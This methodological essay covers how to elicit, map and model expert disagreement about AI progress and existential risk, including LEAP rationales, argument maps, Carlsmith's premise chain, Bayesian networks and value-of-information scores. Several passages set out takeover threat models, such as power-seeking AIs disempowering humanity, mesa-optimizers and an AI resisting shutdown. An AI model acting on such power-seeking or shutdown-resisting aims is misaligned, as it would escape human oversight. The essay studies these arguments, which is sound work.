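A panel can collect reasons from many more people. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asks its members to write a rationale for every forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three surveys. The panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Members get five or six questions in each monthly wave. By June 2026 the panel had reached its eighth wave and begun repeating questions to see whose views had changed.

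Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. If everyone completed twelve surveys, these payments would total about $870,000 a year, excluding prizes and staff costs. The prizes reward accurate forecasts and good rationales. People and language models judge the rationales by criteria that the institute keeps secret so that participants can't write to please the judges.

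In the first three waves, the panel wrote 1.7 million words of rationales. That figure needs some care, because the public wrote about 1.1 million of them. The experts wrote over 460,000, at an average of 92 words per rationale, which is shorter than this paragraph and the one after it together. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, or between seven and nine minutes per question, including the time it took to read the background and choose the numbers. (The timer stopped when people left the page to look something up, so they may have spent longer.)

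For each question, the staff compared the rationales of people with high forecasts to those of people with low ones, and wrote up where the two groups diverged, with quotations. The main text of the paper doesn't explain how they decided that a reason was common, and it mostly uses words like "many" and "several" rather than counts. The paper is therefore more useful for finding out which arguments exist than how many experts hold them.

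Some of the contrasts bear directly on the 2029 question. Experts who expected rapid AI progress by 2030 pointed to steady gains from larger models and more computing power, and to a feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Those who expected slow progress thought that energy or good training data would run short, or that the field would first need a fundamentally different kind of AI. One expert argued that a bottleneck matters more as everything around it speeds up, just as congestion in the Suez Canal would cause greater losses if world shipping grew. Someone could look for this effect inside an AI company.

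In their rationales about self-driving taxis, forecasters disagreed over a different feedback loop. Optimists argued that more cars on the road produce more data, which makes the cars safer and so puts more of them on the road. Sceptics replied that the technology needs separate tuning for each city, so success in Phoenix does little for New York.

The most instructive case is the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved by 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Among people with low forecasts,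 a mathematician thought that current kinds of AI couldn't do such creative work, while others noted that the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Someone relying on the prize rules could have given the same tiny probability for 2027 as the mathematician while expecting AI to solve a problem within months, and nobody could have seen that difference from their numbers alone.

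In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Because the panel's reasons are on record, readers can now check how each one held up. The doubts about creativity look much weaker. The optimists were right about the problem, although their favourite piece of evidence pointed to a different company. The result does not affect the argument from the prize rules, which could still matter to anyone who thinks a solution counts only once the prize is awarded.

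People write their rationales at the same time as their forecasts, so a rationale is probably closer to their actual thinking than something they said on a stage a year earlier. The main weakness is that nobody can ask a follow-up question. LEAP partly makes up for this over successive waves. Murphy has explained that the staff asked panellists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave. Panellists predicted what share of the experts will still regard each limitation as serious at the end of 2030. Any project with a returning panel could do the same with its most common reasons, and would get counts that a summary of free text lacks.

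### Public statements

Some experts will never give researchers an interview or join a panel, but have talked about AI for hours in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments from nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long conversations that often cover AI.

At almost every stage, two models did the same task separately, and a third compared their work with the source and made the final decision. The models first summarised what each guest had said about the effects and risks of AI. From each summary they extracted reasoning chains, each consisting of a conclusion and its supporting premises. They labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left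 unsaid. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, which typically had about five premises each.

Next, the models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. For each pair, they checked whether one person could consistently hold both. If not, they looked for the conflicting premises, and then for the "root" conflicts, which would remain even if the others were settled.

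One pair is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The models found seven conflicts between their views. Four would disappear if the two men agreed on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The rest come from disagreement about whether well-behaved AIs could stop rogue ones, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to new technologies means much when the first failure may leave no chance to recover. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, so having them debate ethics would waste time.

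The same pattern holds across the whole debate about existential risk. Facts make up the largest share of what people say, but they disagree much more about causes and about the future:

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

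Definitions make up the rest. In the debate about jobs, forecasts account for nearly half of the root conflicts, and causal claims for most of the others. AI companionship was the only debate in which values and definitions caused more conflict than their share of the premises would suggest, since people disagree about what a real relationship is. But that sample was small, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

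To check the models' work, two doctoral students extracted the arguments from thirty of the summaries themselves and then reviewed the models' versions. In the first round, one or both of them had reservations about 11 of 109 chains. After Koçak and colleagues improved the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. These results are good, but the students worked from summaries that the models had written, so they wouldn't have noticed errors in those summaries. They also reviewed only the extraction of arguments. The reported check on the later stages, including the search for conflicts on which the main finding depends, is how often the models agreed with one another.

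One might also object that people rarely state their values, so an analysis of transcripts is bound to find few moral disagreements. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and the models inferred 42.5% of the value judgements in their data. They add that an adversarial collaboration, in which opposed experts talked for months, reached the same conclusion. The second reply is stronger, because the values the models inferred are guesses. The finding also concerns only whether AI is dangerous, not what to do about it, where values would probably matter more.

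A deeper limit, which Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, is that people's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced their beliefs. A podcast guest answers the host's questions, chooses arguments that a general audience can follow, and may have an employer listening. Someone may have come to expect an intelligence explosion because a trusted colleague did, and found the arguments later. Interviews and written rationales have the same problem to a lesser degree.

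Whether a stated reason actually affects an expert's forecast matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what evidence would change the expert's mind. The simplest test is to ask the expert, "If this turned out to be false, what would your probability be?" If the probability stays the same, the forecast didn't depend on that reason. The test isn't needed to judge the argument itself, which is as good or bad as its premises, whoever believes it and why.

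Public statements are by far the cheapest source, although Koçak and colleagues warn that each new set of texts requires another round of testing and rewriting the instructions to the models. Public statements also go out of date without anyone noticing. An analyst who relied on Erdil's 2025 podcast appearance would still list him as finding an intelligence explosion implausible. It makes sense to begin with public statements, so that experts aren't asked to repeat what they have already explained. Written rationales can then show what a wider group thinks, and interviews can be saved for people whose reasons remain unclear.

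### Do forecasting projects publish usable arguments?

Some forecasters complain that their field discards the most valuable part of its work, the reasoning behind each forecast. Good forecasters gather facts, look for precedents and build small models, but the organisers publish only a probability. A minister who reads that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't check the figure, tell whether it depends on a fact that has since changed, or adapt it to a slightly different question. The incentives make this worse. Organisers need dozens of questions to tell skill from luck, and they reward accuracy, so a sensible contestant spends little time on each question and writes down as little as possible. On this view, a usable rationale should give sources for its facts, reasons that connect the facts to the forecast, and ideally a model whose numbers the reader can change.

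LEAP handles facts fairly well. Murphy and colleagues trace the Hassabis remark to a newspaper article and sometimes add footnotes that correct or qualify what the experts wrote. LEAP also presents reasons well, since readers can see the opposing arguments on each question side by side.

It does much less well on models. In 92 words, an expert can mention a bottleneck but can't work out how much it would slow progress. Readers also can't tell how much a particular reason affected a forecast, because the summaries separate the arguments from the people who made them. In November 2025 the staff were still looking for a way to publish some of the original rationales without compromising privacy. The closest to a full explanation is the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, in which one person explains how he arrived at his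 numbers on the Millennium Prize and self-driving cars. A synthesis needs similar explanations from Erdil, Kokotajlo and several others.

Numerical forecasts can partly explain a disagreement, because well-chosen questions can show where it lies without any written reasons. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) broke down the variation in experts' economic forecasts and found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. A project can use that finding to decide which reasons to ask for next, although the finding doesn't supply them.

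### A template for one consideration

The staff should record each consideration in the same form, whichever method they use, so that they can compare a podcast remark with an interview answer. Six fields are enough. The example comes from the 2029 case.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that could turn out to be true or false | With computing power fixed, software improvements will stall before they produce an intelligence explosion |
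| Direction | Which way the claim moves the answer, and to which question | Down, for AIs above any human expert before 2029 |
| Size | The holder's probability if the claim is true and if it is false | Unknown; ask Erdil |
| Holder | Who believes it, and their employer | Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind |
| Source | Where they said it, and whether they said it outright or someone inferred it | Conversation with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel; paraphrased |
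| Date | When they said it | November 2026 |

The size of a claim's effect on the forecast is the hardest field to fill in, and staff should leave it empty rather than guess. When an expert gives the numbers, it helps to convert them into a change in the odds, so staff can compare how much weight two people give to a claim even if they start far apart. A fourfold rise in the odds would take Erdil from 20% to 50%, and someone who starts at 50% to 80%. Staff shouldn't simply multiply the factors for several claims, though, because claims overlap. For example, shortages of chips and electricity would both limit the number of experiments, so multiplying their factors would count some of that effect twice.

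If forty panellists cite the same remark by Hassabis, it should count as one consideration held by forty people, not as forty pieces of evidence. When someone changes their mind, as Erdil did, the staff should add a new entry and keep the old one so that readers can see which reasons changed.

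## Setting out the disagreement in argument maps and models

Twenty interviews may produce several hundred claims, too many for a reader to inspect one by one. Project staff need to arrange them so that each claim appears next to the claims it bears on. They can use a list, an argument map, a chain of premises with probabilities, or a network model. More formal structures require more from the experts but let a reader calculate more from the result.

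### Lists

A list is easy to make, and it can have some structure. The wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* starts with a few questions that matter for decisions, such as when AGI will arrive. Under each one are narrower questions whose answers would together settle it, and some of those have sub-questions. The innermost questions are the natural candidates for cruxes.

The page also shows the limits of lists. The cost of running the first AGI appears twice, under the date of its arrival and under the speed of later progress, because it affects both. According to another entry, the amount of trade between AI companies depends on whether intelligence requires a few big insights or many small ones, but a list can only record this kind of dependence in a side note.

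Other lists collect arguments. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out each argument in a few numbered steps, followed by selected counterarguments. The first argument is that people will build AIs that pursue goals autonomously, that people will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the AIs will be competent enough to get their way, so AIs will end up controlling most of the future. One counterargument is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations.

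*List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, AI Impacts' longer version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, warns that the arguments often share evidence or describe the same scenario in different terms. Treating them as separate reasons to worry therefore risks double counting here too. A commenter under *Ten arguments* opposed polling readers on how much each argument multiplies the odds for much the same reason.

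A list can also hide what two sides disagree about. An AI researcher replied with *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, which argues overall that the risk is real but far enough away for work on both capabilities and safety to continue. Much of the dispute is about timing, but a reader who saw only the two titles would think it was about whether the risk exists.

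### An argument map of the 2029 case

In an argument map, each claim is a box, and lines show which claims support or attack others. The map should distinguish reasons that support a claim on their own from premises that support it only in combination. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun gives three separate arguments that the catastrophic risks are manageable, so an opponent who refutes one must still answer the other two. Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent control rests on a single argument whose premises work together, so refuting one premise could undermine the conclusion.

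Whoever draws the map also has to supply the premises that speakers leave out. In the same podcast data, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. The map should mark the supplied premises as inferred, so that speakers can reject them.

Many of the sources for a map of the 2029 case date from November 2026. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that automated AI research will produce so much progress in a single year that AIs will match the best experts in every field by 2030. He answers his critics, including Cindy Wu, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Tillman and Davidson discuss possible bottlenecks in a Forethought podcast episode. In the map below, each claim bears on the one it is indented under, and the main claim holds only if all four claims directly beneath it hold.

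- **Main claim: before 2029, an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert.**
  - **AI companies fully automate AI research in time.**
    - Support: AI research has measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Patel).
      - Attack: most of the work is in defining targets that AIs can't game (Wu).
        - Reply: real breakthroughs show up on many different measures (Patel).
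  - **Automated researchers make progress much faster, even without more chips.**
    - Attack: some ideas only pay off at large scale, so researchers with small experiment budgets could miss them (Tillman and Davidson).
    - Attack: progress also depends on better data (Wu).
      - Reply: better data has come mainly from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields (Patel).
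  - **The feedback loop continues through many orders of magnitude before returns diminish.**
    - Support: AI could become far more efficient than the human brain.
      - Attack: one estimate of how much more efficient rests on a doubtful extrapolation (Tillman).
    - Attack: the evidence is too thin for high confidence (Erdil).
  - **The gains carry over from AI research to every other field.**
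    - Support: learning algorithms are general. The transformer was built for translation and turned out to be good at generating images (Patel).
    - Attack: AIs might excel in the laboratory but not in the real world. (Davidson thinks this wouldn't stop an explosion.)

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the second and third claims, which together make up the software-only singularity that Erdil described to Patel. Researchers studying their disagreement should therefore spend much more time on small experiments and diminishing returns than on whether AI research has measurable targets. They can add the evidence on each claim to the map as further boxes.

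The map doesn't show how much any claim matters. The first claim has a long exchange under it because Patel and Wu happened to argue about it, and a reader who counted boxes would give it too much weight. Dates are also easy to overlook. Patel could accept every other claim on the map and still reject the main one, because his own deadline is 2030. The map also leaves out an intelligence explosion that needs more chips. Companies will keep buying chips, and an explosion that needed them would still count for the 2029 question.

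### Chains of premises

To turn an argument map into a number, someone has to estimate how likely each claim is. The best-known example in this field is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split one route to catastrophe, in which AIs with the wrong objectives seek power over people, into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The argument concerns AIs that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. These are labelled "planning AIs" in the table. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The last two columns show two invented people, whose probabilities for each of the first five premises are 10 percentage points below and above his.

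| Premise | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning AIs become possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
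| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

The total is the product of the probabilities in the column. For Carlsmith, 65% × 80% is 52%, and the third premise reduces that to 21%. The fourth leaves 14%, the fifth 5.4% and the last 5.1%.

The two invented people never differ by more than 20 percentage points on a premise, yet one's overall estimate of the risk is almost seven times the other's. The overall estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, so the effect of a disagreement depends on the ratio between the two answers. The gap between 70% and 90% multiplies the overall estimate by about 1.3, while the gap between 30% and 50% multiplies it by about 1.7. The same gap in percentage points therefore separates the overall estimates more when the premise is less likely.

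One person's total can vary just as much. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, and switching from his column of estimates to the higher one would have been enough to produce that increase.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2029 case. Suppose Kokotajlo gave each of the four claims in the map 84%, conditional on the ones before it, and Erdil gave each 67%. Their totals would be 50% and 20%, so mild differences on every claim could account for their whole disagreement. They would reach the same totals if both gave the first and last claims 84% each, but Kokotajlo gave the two claims about the feedback loop a combined 71% and Erdil gave them a combined 28%. Erdil's comments to Patel suggest the second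 version. The only way to be sure is to ask both men for all four numbers. The next step is to work out which claims would move them most.

Critics of premise chains have three main complaints, all of which Carlsmith raised against his own argument. One is that the premises aren't independent. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each is conditional on the earlier premises, but people find it hard to estimate them that way. Someone who assumes that safe AIs are very hard to build, and that AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage, should think the next step much more likely than someone judging it from today's world. If people don't adjust fully for this, their final probability will be too low.

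Another complaint is that long chains of premises push the final probability down. A cautious person who never goes above 95% on any premise can't give a six-premise argument more than 74%, however good it is. In the podcast data, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 on average against 5.47), so this bias would count slightly more against the pessimistic ones.

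Carlsmith replied that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many steps. He also tried the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He then rewrote it as an argument that things will go well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and made his answers consistent. Carlsmith himself doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias.

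Rewording a premise is still a useful check, because it can reveal probabilities that a forecaster implied but never stated. In the short version, Carlsmith gave 35% to the premise that safe AIs would be much harder to build, without assuming strong incentives. In the long version, he gave it 40% if there were strong incentives, which he thought 80% likely. These figures are consistent only if he would give the premise 15% when strong incentives are absent, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. An interviewer could ask him whether 15% sounds right.

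The last complaint is that a chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Someone might release a dangerous AI by accident, or build one out of curiosity despite having little incentive to. Carlsmith accepted that his figure was a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He defended the six premises as a fair picture of his own main uncertainties, and said he would feel far less worried if one of them were false. That defence works for Carlsmith, but someone who mostly fears that AI will give a dictator too much power would get a low number from this chain and still be very worried.

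A chain also lets other people check an argument piece by piece. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own list of claims, which are close to his but not identical. One of its claims is that some AIs will know whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can test more easily than "disempowerment".

### Network models

A network model deals with the first complaint by showing which claims depend on which. In the most common kind, a Bayesian network, each claim is a node. An arrow from one node to another means the probability of the second claim depends on whether the first is true. Each node has a table that gives the claim's probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it.

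Two of the claims in the 2029 map share a cause, which makes them a good example. If the most valuable ideas only show their worth in huge experiments, automated researchers will be slower and the feedback loop will stall sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that ideas are like this:

| | Ideas need huge experiments | Small experiments are enough | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
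| Automated researchers are much faster | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| The loop continues for long enough | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Both | 10% | 63% | 36.5% |

Multiplying the two overall figures gives 31.5%, which is too low because it ignores their shared cause. The network gives the right figure and can be updated with new evidence. If an AI company published data proving that small experiments are enough, the figure would rise to 63%, and the experts would not need to answer every question again.

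*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names these as the two main advantages of Bayesian networks for AI risk. The disadvantage is that the networks take a lot of work to build. A yes-or-no node needs two probabilities if one such node points to it, eight if three do, and 1,024 if ten do. Experts find it hard to give even a few well-calibrated numbers of this kind. In debates about AI catastrophe, they also disagree about which arrows to draw.

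People have been drawing such networks for at least ten years. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) diagrams how an AI that keeps improving itself could seize control, as a basis for later calculation. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, aimed to turn the whole debate into a model that could produce probabilities. It started from a 2019 diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

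The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), explains the model part by part. It starts with analogies, such as human evolution, and general beliefs about AI. These bear on the possible paths to high-level machine intelligence and on how suddenly its abilities might grow afterwards. Another part deals with whether training could produce "mesa-optimizers", learned systems that pursue goals of their own, and another with how much various kinds of safety research would help. The model ends with failure scenarios, in which either one AI or a group of them gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, or people lose control gradually.

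In one path through the model, whether advanced AIs will act as agents affects whether they would try to improve themselves or design successors. How fast their abilities could grow depends on both that and whether such improvement is feasible, and the speed of growth affects the chance of catastrophe. Experts disagree at every step. An arrow means only that one answer is informative about another, so an arrow can run from an analogy with evolution to a forecast, even though the analogy causes nothing.

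The team planned to find out what experts meant by their terms before asking them for numbers. Each expert would sort a set of cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices aloud. They could copy a card that belonged in two groups or add one that was missing. Later the team would ask each expert for probabilities and how confident they were in them. The software would then draw values at random from the resulting ranges, run them through the network many times and report the spread of results. Users could replace any expert's estimate with their own.

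They also wanted the model to include the chance that it was wrong, or that long-range forecasting doesn't work. That would have let Erdil include his distrust of takeoff models, which a chain of claims about AI can't represent.

The project didn't get that far. When the team described the card sorting in 2021, they had tried it only among themselves and hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. The 2022 report has a detailed map and a first version of the software that can accept probabilities, but the team hadn't yet collected the experts' probabilities. Perhaps the main practical lesson for a new project is that drawing the structure took a team of mostly volunteers a year or two, and the harder job of filling it in had barely begun. A five-node network that Erdil and Kokotajlo had filled in would be more useful than a large one without numbers.

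Language models have since made argument maps and models much faster to draw. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used them to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, extracting first the structure and then the probabilities. One of his test cases was Carlsmith's report, and he says the system does in minutes what would take weeks by hand. He also describes the extraction as imperfect and the checks on it as preliminary. Drawing networks this quickly brings a danger, because a finished network looks authoritative, and a reader who sees "36.5%" and a tidy diagram can easily forget that somebody chose the arrows.

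### Asking each side whether it recognises its own view

People are the best judges of whether a map describes their views correctly. Before publishing the map of the 2029 case, the staff should show it to Erdil and Kokotajlo separately and ask each to cross out anything he doesn't believe, add what is missing and point to the part that does most to explain his forecast. Each should also check the wording of any premise that someone else inferred for him.

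A set of arguments can fail to capture a person's reasons for a view. One commenter under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was worried about AI but thought that none of the ten arguments explained that worry very well, and so voted that the search for arguments wasn't finished. The list might still accurately describe other people's reasons. But if Kokotajlo said that the map of the 2029 case didn't explain his view very well, the project would have to interview him again.

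With a chain or a network, the staff can also ask Erdil for a probability at each step, multiply them through and check whether the result is near 20%. If it is 5%, he may not have taken the earlier steps as given, or he may believe in a route that the map leaves out, such as an explosion that uses new chips. He may also decide that 20% was too high. The staff shouldn't adjust his answers to make them fit, because the mismatch is a finding and he has to explain it.

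Kokotajlo and Erdil will sometimes want different maps. Kokotajlo might see one continuous process where Erdil sees a loop that depends on overcoming several separate obstacles. In that case, the project should publish both maps and mark the claims they share, because imposing one structure on both men would decide part of the disagreement in advance.

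## Finding the questions whose answers would change minds

The map of the 2029 case contains more than a dozen claims, and settling most of them would hardly change either man's forecast. A project needs to find the few that would, and some questions that sound like cruxes are not. For example, in the data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, a forecaster under the alias Eve gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. She was asked to imagine that, before 2030, at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks would rely on AI and a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. She thought this 15% likely, but her probability of extinction would still be 3% if it happened.

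Before doing any research, staff can find out which questions, or cruxes, would change people's minds if answered, by asking people for a few probabilities and calculating two scores. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to improve their forecast of the ultimate question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

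### Value of information

Let U be the event in the ultimate question and c the event in the crux. Then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is easiest to understand in terms of surprise. Statisticians measure the surprise of an outcome by the negative logarithm of the probability that someone gave it. An outcome you were certain of scores zero, and one you gave 1% scores about 4.6. KL(new ‖ old) is the extra surprise you should expect, on average, if the new probability is right and you keep using the old one. For a yes-or-no question with a new probability p and an old probability q,

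KL(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. Suppose someone gives U a 10% chance and c a 20% chance. They would raise U to 30% if c happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't.

- If c happens, the divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154.
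- If c doesn't happen, it is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.1) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.9), or about 0.017.
- The VOI is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044.

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. With logarithms to base 2, the same value is 0.064 bits.

Whether 0.044 is a lot depends on the most that any answer could be worth. Learning for certain whether U will happen would remove all of the person's uncertainty, which would be worth 0.1 × ln(1/0.1) + 0.9 × ln(1/0.9), or 0.325 nats. This maximum is called the entropy of U. The crux is worth 13.6% of it, so the person expects the crux to remove 13.6% of their uncertainty on average. If c happened, they would be less certain than before, because 30% is closer to even odds than 10% is, though they would still be better informed.

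Dividing by the maximum also lets us compare people whose starting probabilities are far apart. Someone who gives U a one-in-a-million chance can't consistently expect more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that would raise their probability to 0.1%. Their raw VOI will therefore be tiny even for the best questions. McCaslin and colleagues began using the percentage only after collecting their data, because they found the raw numbers hard to interpret.

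Because the measure uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 1% counts more than eighty times as much as a move from 50% to 50.9%, although both are 0.9 percentage points. This weighting makes sense if a tenfold change in a small risk matters a great deal, but someone who cares only about percentage points would rank some cruxes differently.

The next table shows three candidate cruxes for the 2029 question, with invented probabilities for Erdil, who starts at 20%.

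| Candidate crux | Chance it happens | His forecast if it does | If it doesn't | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's research speeds up tenfold by the end of 2027 without extra chips | 10% | 80% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Published data show that small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale | 50% | 30% | 10% | 6.5% |
| By mid-2027, an AI designs a successor that beats leading specialists in every field | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 2.3% |

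The last event would change his mind the most if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, and he would then move only from 20% to 19.3%. The much less exciting question about small experiments is nearly three times as informative.

### Value of discrimination

A crux c can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. VOD measures how much learning whether c happened is expected to reduce their disagreement, again using KL divergence. McCaslin and colleagues define the disagreement between two people as the divergence of the first person's probability from the second's, plus the divergence of the second's from the first's. They count both directions because nobody knows who is right. They then calculate what the disagreement would be if c happened and if it didn't, and average the two, weighted by the probability of c. For that probability, they use the geometric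 mean of the two people's odds. VOD is the present disagreement minus this average, and can be expressed as a percentage of the present disagreement.

Suppose a worried expert and a sceptic give these answers:

| | Worried expert | Sceptic | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of U now | 20% | 1% | 0.610 |
| Chance of U if c happens | 29% | 5.5% | 0.458 |
| Chance of U if c doesn't happen | 14% | 0.5% | 0.470 |
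| Chance of c | 40% | 10% | |

Their odds on c are 0.667 and 0.111, and the geometric mean is 0.272, which is a probability of 21.4%. Their expected disagreement after learning the answer is 0.214 × 0.458 + 0.786 × 0.470, or 0.467. That is 0.143 less than the present 0.610, so they can expect the answer to remove about 23% of their disagreement.

If c happens, the gap between the two people's probabilities widens from 19 percentage points to 23.5, but the expert's probability falls from twenty times the sceptic's to about five times. If c doesn't happen, the gap narrows to 13.5 points, but the expert's probability rises to 28 times the sceptic's. KL divergence, which takes account of both the difference and the ratio, falls in either case. A synthesis should print all the probabilities alongside the VOD, because some readers will care more about one of these measures than the other.

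VOD can also be negative. Suppose Erdil and Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20% and 50%, and both gave a 20% chance to a worldwide pause in AI development that would reduce the chance of an explosion to 1%. To be consistent, they would have to give about 25% and 62% if there were no pause. Learning whether a pause will happen would be worth 8% of the maximum VOI to Erdil and 22% to Kokotajlo, which is a lot for both. But their expected disagreement would rise by about 16%, because they would probably learn that there will be no pause, and their forecasts would then be further apart. A project should therefore study the chance of a pause if it wants to forecast the explosion, but not if it wants to understand why the two men disagree.

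### Do interviews produce better questions?

McCaslin and colleagues used VOI to test the questions from their 24 interviews about extinction. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the staff used these quick forecasts, among other things, to choose a shorter list. The same eight then spent around 20 minutes on each of 13 questions. At that pace, all 75 would have taken each of them 25 hours. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated a few questions each. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

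On average, the interview questions due to be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions for the same period (p = .025). Interview questions about 2050 to 2070 were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The table lists the superforecasters' top five questions, followed by the worried experts' top two, with the average share of the maximum VOI for each group.

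| Question | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems kill over a million people without anyone intending it, and experts think the response hasn't reduced the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting certain homes or jobs | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
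| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction are possible and will become affordable | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and, by several tests, aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2070, spending on computing power is high, experts find alignment very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |

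The best platform question, whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.3% with the superforecasters. Questions about AI playing chess and making films scored close to zero. The platform questions' lower scores aren't surprising, because platforms choose questions for other reasons, such as general interest.

The ninefold difference probably overstates what the interviews contributed. Most of the interview questions had passed a screening that used quick forecasts by the same eight people, while the platform questions had been chosen for popularity. Two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half of the screening were later rated in full and scored 0.02% and 0.26%. Their average of 0.14% was close to the average of 0.12% for the ten platform questions. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing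 many questions and discarding most of them.

Individual scores are even less certain. On the question about people losing access to their money or vote, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said that it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scores 25% of the maximum VOI and accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the question's average score across eight people. McCaslin and colleagues reasonably kept it because one unusual person in a tiny sample may represent a real faction among forecasters. But no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group, so the order of the table could easily change with another sample.

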